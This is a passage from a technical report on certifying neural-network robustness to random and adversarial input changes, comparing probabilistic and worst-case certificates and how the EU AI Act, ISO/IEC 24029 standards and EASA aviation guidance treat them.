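Drawing the curve requires estimating a very small flip probability for each of many inputs, and splitting takes too much computation to use on all of them. Li and colleagues therefore measure the original answer's lead under a modest number of perturbations, then estimate the flip probability from the lead's mean and standard deviation, assuming it is normally distributed. If the mean is five standard deviations above zero, the estimated probability is about one in 3.5 million. The assumption is least reliable for extremely rare flips, so they use splitting to correct the estimates.

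The proxy certificates of Zargarbashi and colleagues limit wrong approvals to 5% on average over both the inputs and the images used to set the threshold. With a particular set of these images, the true rate can be higher.

### When nobody knows the distribution

Different kinds of random noise can flip a network's predictions at very different rates, even under the same limit on pixel changes. Weng and colleagues added random noise to 100 MNIST images and counted an image as flipped if any noisy copy changed the prediction of a two-layer convolutional network. Noise drawn uniformly between $-0.25$ and $0.25$ flipped 25% of the images, while noise that moved every pixel by exactly 0.25, up or down at random, flipped 72%.

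Wang and colleagues search for the most harmful admissible distribution by training a small network to choose the centres, spreads and weights of a mixture of Gaussians. They draw coarse noise patterns from this mixture, enlarge them to the size of the image and limit the change to each pixel. Training adjusts the mixture to reduce the classifier's margin in favour of the correct answer. They then draw new samples from the final distribution to measure how often the classifier's correct answers stay correct.

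For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 16/255 per pixel value, 97.2% of correct answers survived uniform noise and 95.3% survived Gaussian noise. Only 76.3% survived the learned noise, and none survived AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. Testing with independent noise therefore greatly overstated the network's tolerance of other random changes. The enlargement makes the learned patterns smooth, so neighbouring pixels change in similar ways, which may explain part of the difference.

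Wang and colleagues call the method conservative, and it is more conservative than assuming Gaussian noise, but their own results show that the search missed the worst distribution. The worst distribution that is allowed to depend on the image should do at least as much harm as the worst one that isn't, because the first set of distributions includes the second. Yet the estimated minimum survival rate was 84.2% when the noise could depend on the image and 73.3% when it couldn't, so the true minimum in the first case must be at least 10.9 points below the estimate.

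The user still has to choose the set of admissible distributions. If the set is too narrow, it may exclude variation that real cameras produce, and if it includes every distribution within the size limit, the problem becomes worst-case certification.

### A certified image that is easy to flip

Suppose a photograph with 150,528 values lies 0.12 from a flat boundary, and $\omega$ is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, about five of the 255 brightness steps. The flip probability is $\Phi(-0.12/0.02)=\Phi(-6)$, or about one in a billion. Three million noisy copies would almost certainly produce no flips, which would certify a flip probability of at most one in a million.

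The noise has a length of about 7.8, but an attack needs just over 0.12. The gap again comes from the factor of $\sqrt d$. If all the pixel values matter equally, an attacker could flip the answer by changing 8% of them by one brightness step each. Randomized smoothing could turn the same noise into a worst-case guarantee, but only for the smoothed classifier and with a radius of at most 0.12.

A one-pixel shift can also flip the answer without any attacker. In the earlier example, the shift had a length of about 19, and moving just over 0.6% of that length towards the boundary is enough to cross it. Even if the shift's direction were unrelated to the boundary, about eight in 1,000 images like this one would flip, which is roughly eight million times the flip probability under noise.

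The certificate is still correct, because it only covers independent noise in every pixel. A tester who expects the camera to move can add shifts to $\omega$ and use the same sampling method without new theory. If the perturbations include this one-pixel shift 1% of the time and it flips the answer, the flip probability is at least 1%, and a few hundred runs will probably include a flip.

### When the guarantee is enough

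The main argument for accepting a small flip probability is that the worst-case requirement often rejects every useful network. Wang and colleagues tested 12 ordinarily trained combinations of network and dataset. On each, at most 0.02% of correct answers survived AutoAttack, while 52% to 87% survived the learned noise. Someone choosing among these networks for a setting without attackers would learn much more from the noise results, because the AutoAttack results barely distinguish them.

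Worst-case guarantees are also harder to obtain. Brau and colleagues note that exactly verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. According to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, worst-case robustness can require arbitrarily many training examples. For some classes of problem, tolerating even a tiny fraction of bad perturbations reduces that number to what ordinary learning requires.

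Engineers already accept small failure probabilities in other systems. Zhao gives the example of a nuclear plant's emergency shutdown system, where engineers measure the probability that it fails each time it has to act. He argues that safety is a property of the whole system, which may have backups and human supervision, so the acceptable flip probability depends on what happens after a flip. But a backup helps less if it fails on the same inputs. Jung and colleagues found that most of the images that flipped GPT-5.5's answer also flipped Qwen3-VL-8B's, so a second network may be a poor backup for the first.

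The first objection is that even a small flip probability can produce many flips at large scale. With a billion uses a day, a probability of one in a million means about a thousand flips a day. That is trivial for a program that sorts holiday photographs, but it would be intolerable if each flip could injure someone. Even a limit of one in a trillion would allow about one flip every three years.

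Companies test language models on hundreds or thousands of queries, but the models then answer billions a day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured the probability that a randomly sampled answer to each test query would be harmful, for instance by giving instructions for making a dangerous chemical. They then extrapolated from the ten riskiest queries to estimate the risk across a much larger set of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk of misuse across 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual risk.

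These failures come from different queries and random word choice, not from small changes to one input, so the forecasts don't measure input sensitivity. But the forecasts show that a few unusual inputs can account for much of the risk, and an average over a small test can easily miss them. The forecasts also assume that users will send the same kinds of queries as the testers.

A more serious objection is that inputs aren't always random, even when nobody intends harm. Suppose a design program generates a million random variations of a picture and keeps the one that a network scores highest. If the network wrongly gives a very high score to one variation in a million, there is a 63% chance that at least one such variation appears, and the program will then probably choose it. A certified error rate of one in a million is correct for each random variation but doesn't apply to the one the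 program selects.

Feedback can have the same effect more slowly. If sellers retake a product photograph until a filter accepts it, the accepted photographs will include more of the filter's mistakes than a random sample would. A robot's actions also determine what its camera sees next, so one mistake can lead to a view where another is more likely. Testing either network on independent perturbations of ordinary photographs would miss these effects.

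Webb and colleagues accept that their measure may not be appropriate when there is an effective adversary, because the distance to the nearest failure may then matter more than how common failures are. The same reasoning applies when a strong optimizer is selecting the inputs. If selection is weak, a tester can run the whole process many times and count the failures among the inputs it selects. If the search can reach any perturbation within a size limit, only a worst-case certificate covers what it may find.

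## What do standards and law ask for?

The European Union's AI Act requires certain AI systems to withstand both accidental errors and deliberate manipulation, but it doesn't set a maximum flip rate, a perturbation size or a confidence level. It leaves those details to technical standards, and the standards available so far leave most of them to the company that builds the system.

### Errors and attacks in the AI Act

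Article 15 of the Act applies to high-risk systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness, decide on university admissions or form part of a medical device. Article 15(4) requires these systems to be as resilient as possible to "errors, faults or inconsistencies" within the system or its environment. Article 15(5) requires resilience against unauthorised third parties who exploit a system's vulnerabilities to change its use, outputs or performance. The attacks it lists include adversarial examples and data poisoning, the manipulation of training data.

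*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) matches Article 15(4) with non-adversarial robustness and Article 15(5) with adversarial robustness. On this reading, sensor noise that changes a diagnosis falls under the first and a perturbation computed to change it falls under the second, although the network processes both inputs in the same way.

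A worst-case certificate can therefore support claims under both Article 15(4) and Article 15(5), as long as its set of perturbations includes the noise and the attack. A probabilistic certificate can support a claim only under Article 15(4), because an attacker doesn't draw perturbations from the distribution that the certificate assumes.

The match is approximate because both paragraphs cover more than small input changes. Article 15(4) also covers faults inside the system and feedback loops, in which a system that keeps learning is influenced by its own earlier outputs. Article 15(5) includes attempts to extract confidential information from a model.

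Nolte and colleagues criticize the AI Act for separating intentional from unintentional causes of harm, which an earlier EU law treats together. The Cybersecurity Act of 2019 defines a cyber threat as any circumstance, event or action that could harm network and information systems or the people who use them, whether or not the harm is intended. The AI Act puts the unintentional causes under "robustness" and only the intentional ones under "cybersecurity".

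This causes a practical problem, because a system certified under the Cybersecurity Act counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, as far as the certificate covers them. It is then unclear which definition of cybersecurity applies. (Such a certificate is an official document about a product, not a mathematical guarantee.)

The wording is also stricter for errors than for attacks. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors but only "resilient" to attacks. Nolte and colleagues suggest that this is because providers have more control over errors than over attacks. Mathematically, resilience to attacks is the harder requirement, since it means resisting every perturbation of a given size rather than most of them.

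Article 15(4) requires systems to be "as resilient as possible", which probably still allows ordinary noise to change an answer occasionally. The Act requires providers to consider the system's purpose and the state of the art, and it accepts some remaining risk. A certified limit on the probability that noise changes an answer might therefore be enough if such a change does little harm.

The choice of measure could matter as much as the wording. Nolte and colleagues note that researchers often measure robustness by comparing accuracy with and without perturbations, and ask for official guidance on which accuracy measure to use. But any such comparison can miss changed predictions when new errors and corrections offset each other, as in Cidon and colleagues' JPEG test. A lender's system could pass an accuracy comparison and still reject some applicants because of trivial differences in their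 data.

### Later deadlines and unfinished standards

Article 15 doesn't yet bind the providers of high-risk systems. An amendment, the AI Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the start date for stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reports. For AI built into products such as medical devices and machinery, the date is now 2 August 2028, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the delay was partly meant to give companies access to the necessary standards before the requirements take effect.

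The most important of these are harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. Companies don't have to follow them, but the law presumes that a company following them meets the requirements they cover. The Commission originally asked for the AI standards by 30 April 2025. They were still in development in November 2026, when the EU's ombudswoman asked the Commission to make the process more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

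Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, report that the EU had by then adopted only one international document on robustness, ISO/IEC TR 24029-1. It gives an overview of ways to assess neural networks, but is too general for a company to use in deciding which perturbations to test or how many flips are acceptable.

### Proofs in ISO/IEC 24029-2

The next part of the same series, ISO/IEC 24029-2 (International Organization for Standardization [ISO], 2023), is more specific. It defines stability as the extent to which a network's output stays the same when its inputs change, and sensitivity as the extent to which the output varies. Neither definition depends on why the inputs change, and the standard applies to conditions that change "naturally or adversarially". In its first example, which involves no attacker, two scans of the same patient differ because the patient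 has moved slightly or the light in the room has changed.

(A note in the standard describes a more sensitive network as "less likely" to change its output when a change in the input is informative. This contradicts the definition, and the drafters presumably meant "more likely".)

A stability criterion has to hold for every input in a stated set, called the domain, not just for test examples. For instance, a network might have to recognise a car in a photograph after any rotation of up to 5 degrees. Tests can't cover every angle, so the standard relies on formal methods, such as the solvers described earlier. These give a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result.

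Such a proof is a worst-case certificate, so it holds whether the tilt comes from a loose camera or an attacker, but it applies only to that one photograph. The standard also describes global properties, which hold for all possible inputs, but these are harder to specify when the inputs are pixels.

### Samples in the draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3

The third part of the series deals with statistical methods. In a draft from December 2025, ISO (2025) defines stability as the ability to produce "invariant output under specified perturbations on input". A company therefore has to list the perturbations before it can test for them. The draft accepts several kinds of evidence:

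- The fall in performance when the inputs are perturbed.
- The share of tests that fail. One test swaps neighbouring letters in a text and checks whether the output changes, so the failure rate is a flip rate.
- An estimate that the probability of failure lies below a critical level. The draft cites Webb and colleagues' splitting method as one way to obtain it.
- The share of inputs that a network misclassifies under attacks of limited size, such as PGD.

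The company must choose and justify its thresholds before testing, which prevents it from adjusting them to fit the results. But the rule for failure rates compares the measured rate directly with the threshold and doesn't mention a confidence level. A network that fails none of 100 tests would therefore meet a 1% limit, although this is too little evidence for a probabilistic certificate.

Some of the other evidence is weaker still. The draft suggests that low entropy, where the network puts most of its probability on one answer, is a sign of robustness, but a confident answer can be easy to flip, as the softmax example showed. Failing to find an error with PGD also doesn't prove that none exists, and the draft acknowledges that statistical methods can't provide the guarantees of formal ones.

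The draft is more thorough about hardware changes. Under the draft, a company that moves a network to a different machine should check whether the new arithmetic, including any change in the order of calculations, affects stability. This check could reveal the rounding effects that Yuan and colleagues found in language models, but only if the tests use realistic combinations of hardware and batch size.

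Unlike the AI Act, the draft counts adversarial robustness as part of a system's robustness within its intended domain, alongside noise and rare inputs. Randomized smoothing uses random samples to support a worst-case guarantee, so it doesn't fit neatly into the second or third part of the series.

The draft could still change. ISO lists it as under development, with voting closed. The Institute for Standardization of Serbia dates that stage to 28 April 2026 in *ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3*.

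### What aviation guidance asks for

Aviation guidance is closer to a list of tests an engineer could run. In 2024, EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, published a concept paper for companies that want approval to use machine learning in safety-related systems. The paper shows what the agency expects, though it isn't binding.

A company should verify that its trained model is stable under the perturbations it expects in service, such as sensor noise. The checks should cover all the operating conditions the company designed the model for, including unusual combinations at the edges of that range. A separate objective covers robustness in adverse conditions, such as snow or fog in front of a camera. As the image experiments showed, training that helps with noise can make a network worse in fog, so meeting one objective doesn't show that the model meets the other.

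EASA says the tests for adverse conditions should include "adversarial" cases, which it defines as cases that don't follow from the system's requirements but may still affect its behaviour. This definition doesn't depend on an attacker's intent. The agency suggests using a solver to imitate an adversary, then adding the harmful inputs the solver finds to the training data. A different chapter deals with information security, so the purpose of searching for a worst case here is ordinary safety.

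EASA regards formal methods as promising but currently limited to local evaluations. A company can prove that a model is stable around particular inputs, but the agency wants evidence for the whole range of operating conditions. For a model that processes camera images, that evidence will mostly have to come from tests.

The company should repeat the stability and robustness checks after converting the model to run on its final hardware, because converting a network to 8-bit numbers can change its answers. It should also analyse how stable training is when the data or the random starting weights change. A certificate for one trained network can't cover this, because each such change produces a different network.

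The agency has since begun to turn this guidance into rules. On 10 November 2025, it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the part of the AI Act that contains Article 15 (EASA, 2026). Public comments closed in March 2026, and the agency had not yet published its responses in September (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

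In June 2026, EASA (2026) also released a draft third issue of the concept paper. It adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and operations in which the human user may not be present. If no one is there to notice an odd answer, a small input change that flips the network's output could have more serious consequences.

### Collision avoidance

Collision-avoidance systems show why engineers may want a worst-case proof even when they don't expect an attack. ACAS Xu advises drones how to avoid other aircraft. Researchers compressed its large table of advice into 45 small neural networks, each with five inputs, such as the distance and direction of the other aircraft. Each network chooses among "clear of conflict" and four kinds of turn.

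In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues used a solver to check these networks. Among other properties, they proved that most of the networks never output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is nearby, directly ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance, angle and speed. The other aircraft could appear anywhere in those ranges, and a single missed warning could be fatal even though the other pilot isn't trying to fool the network.

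The proof rules out one dangerous answer throughout a region, but the property doesn't require the answer to stay the same. A network that advises a left turn for some positions and a right turn for others has to switch somewhere, so it can't be stable at every input. ISO also mentions air traffic collision avoidance as a field where people can specify global properties, because each input has a clear meaning.

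Such proofs are feasible partly because the networks are small, with 300 ReLUs each. The gap between random noise and a worst-case change is much smaller than for photographs, because with five inputs the factor $\sqrt d$ is only about 2.2. Random tests would therefore find many failures more easily, but they could still miss a small region of wrong answers.

The proof covers a single decision. After a drone turns, its new position changes the next input, so a safe answer at every step doesn't by itself prove the whole flight is safe. ISO covers that with a separate property, reachability, which concerns whether a system can ever reach a dangerous state.

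### Robustness of what, and to what?

Tamponi and colleagues argue that a general requirement of robustness means little until it specifies which aspect of performance should stay stable and which changes the system should withstand. They start with the common idea that small input changes should cause only small output changes, which leaves open what counts as small, which output matters and how much it may change.

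Which aspect of performance matters depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A video filter for children should rarely let harmful material through, even if it blocks some harmless videos. A shop might accept false alarms from a system that catches most shoplifters. The same perturbation could make the filter block more videos and the shop's system raise more alarms, which would be tolerable for the filter but might overwhelm the shop's staff.

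Which input changes matter also depends on how the model is used. Attacks are a serious concern for self-driving cars but may not matter to an epidemiologist who forecasts the spread of a virus. Tamponi and colleagues say the main factors in deciding which perturbations to test are the use case, the data and the type of model.

Earlier examples support their argument. A network can give an image the same label under sensor noise but a different one after a one-pixel shift. Its probabilities can also change a lot while the label stays the same.

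A standard can't list every perturbation for every use, and a very detailed one would soon become outdated. Tamponi and colleagues therefore propose general standards for shared terms, more specific ones for each field, and a collection of tests that experts keep up to date. The draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 requires companies to specify the perturbations and thresholds, but it lets a company choose perturbations that its system handles well, as long as it can justify the choice. Field-specific standards could prevent this by setting a minimum list, such as exposure changes and small shifts for any system that processes photographs.

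The table shows which kind of certificate could support each demand. None of these certificates would be enough on its own to show compliance with the law.

| Demand | Certificate that could support it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15(4): sensor noise and other random variation | Probabilistic | Variation outside the stated distribution |
| AI Act, Article 15(4): users who reword a request | Probabilistic, for a stated way of generating rewordings | **None** covers every rewording with the same meaning |
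| AI Act, Article 15(4): internal faults and feedback loops | **None** | Both kinds assume a fixed, working network |
| AI Act, Article 15(5): adversarial examples | Worst-case | Attacks outside the stated set |
| AI Act, Article 15(5): data poisoning and theft of information | **None** | Both kinds take the trained network as given |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2: stability over a domain | Worst-case, from a formal method | For images, usually everything beyond the neighbourhood of one input |
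| Draft ISO/IEC 24029-3: failure probability below a critical level | Probabilistic | Perturbations that the company didn't specify |
| Draft ISO/IEC 24029-3: error rate under attacks of limited size | Worst-case, which gives an upper limit on the rate | Larger or different attacks |
| Aviation guidance: stability under sensor noise | Probabilistic | A guarantee for every input in the operating range |
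| Aviation guidance: snow, fog and unfamiliar inputs | Probabilistic, for simulated weather only | **None** covers real weather or unfamiliar inputs in general |
| Aviation guidance: stability of the training process | **None** | Differences between training runs |
| Collision avoidance: no dangerous answer within a region | Worst-case proof of that property | Sequences of decisions and inputs outside the region |
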